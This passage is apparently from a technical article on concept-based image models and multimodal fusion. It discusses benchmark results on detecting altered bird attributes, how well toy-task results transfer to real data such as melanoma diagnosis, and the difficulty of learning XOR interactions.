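| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained together | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The first two columns have to be interpreted together, because a model that always answers "absent" would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The networks for single concepts scored almost exactly that. The two standard models average about 46% and 44% across the two columns, slightly worse than guessing, as one would expect if they mostly report the usual attributes of the species. Concept embeddings average 66%, so they respond to the change, but far less reliably than people, who average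 95%.

Training on labels for individual photographs instead of species lists didn't help. The standard models then detected the new attribute in only 27% to 33% of the images, perhaps because those labels are so inconsistent. CLIP and similar larger pretrained models did somewhat better. Given a choice between an attribute's possible values, they picked the new one 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. They still chose the old value in 18% to 27% of cases.

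Some of the errors could come from the generated images, since the concept models were trained only on photographs. But people easily interpret the images, and the team selected only species that a separate classifier always recognised in unaltered generated images. Testing the concept models on those unaltered images would show how much of the drop comes from the generator and how much from the changed attribute.

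### When a toy result carries over

Success on a toy task does not reliably transfer to real data. MultiFIX recovered the circle rule because circles are easy to recognise and the two concepts determine the label. In melanoma diagnosis, the table did not help because the image feature already predicted the diagnosis as well as anything the team tried. High scores on real data may not transfer either. The concept model that scored 96.9% on ordinary bird photographs detected only 34.3% of the new attributes.

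Failures on toy tasks also matter, even though the tasks are artificial. SUB's results suggest that detectors infer a bird's attributes from others that always accompany them, as happened with the playing cards. Other toy failures have real counterparts, including leakage in models of skin lesions and birds, and correct driving decisions based on poor concepts.

The XOR failure is harder to judge. Malafaia and colleagues doubted in 2024 that it would matter much in practice, because they expected each real data source to correlate with the label to some extent. The melanoma data support this, since a model using the table alone scored 0.627. Both parts of the network therefore have something to learn from the start, so the XOR stall probably doesn't explain why fusion failed to help there.

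The low interaction shares in trained models are weaker support for their view, because a model that can't learn an XOR will show no interaction even if the data contain one. Hessel and Lee also found that adding separate scores for each modality soon becomes inadequate as logical rules involve more facts. With one yes-or-no fact per modality, only XOR and its complement need an interaction. With three per modality, they sampled over five million random rules, and a sum of separate scores could not reproduce any of them. Real rules aren't random, so this result doesn't measure how common interactions are in practice, but it does mean the simplest toy tasks can make them look rarer than they are.
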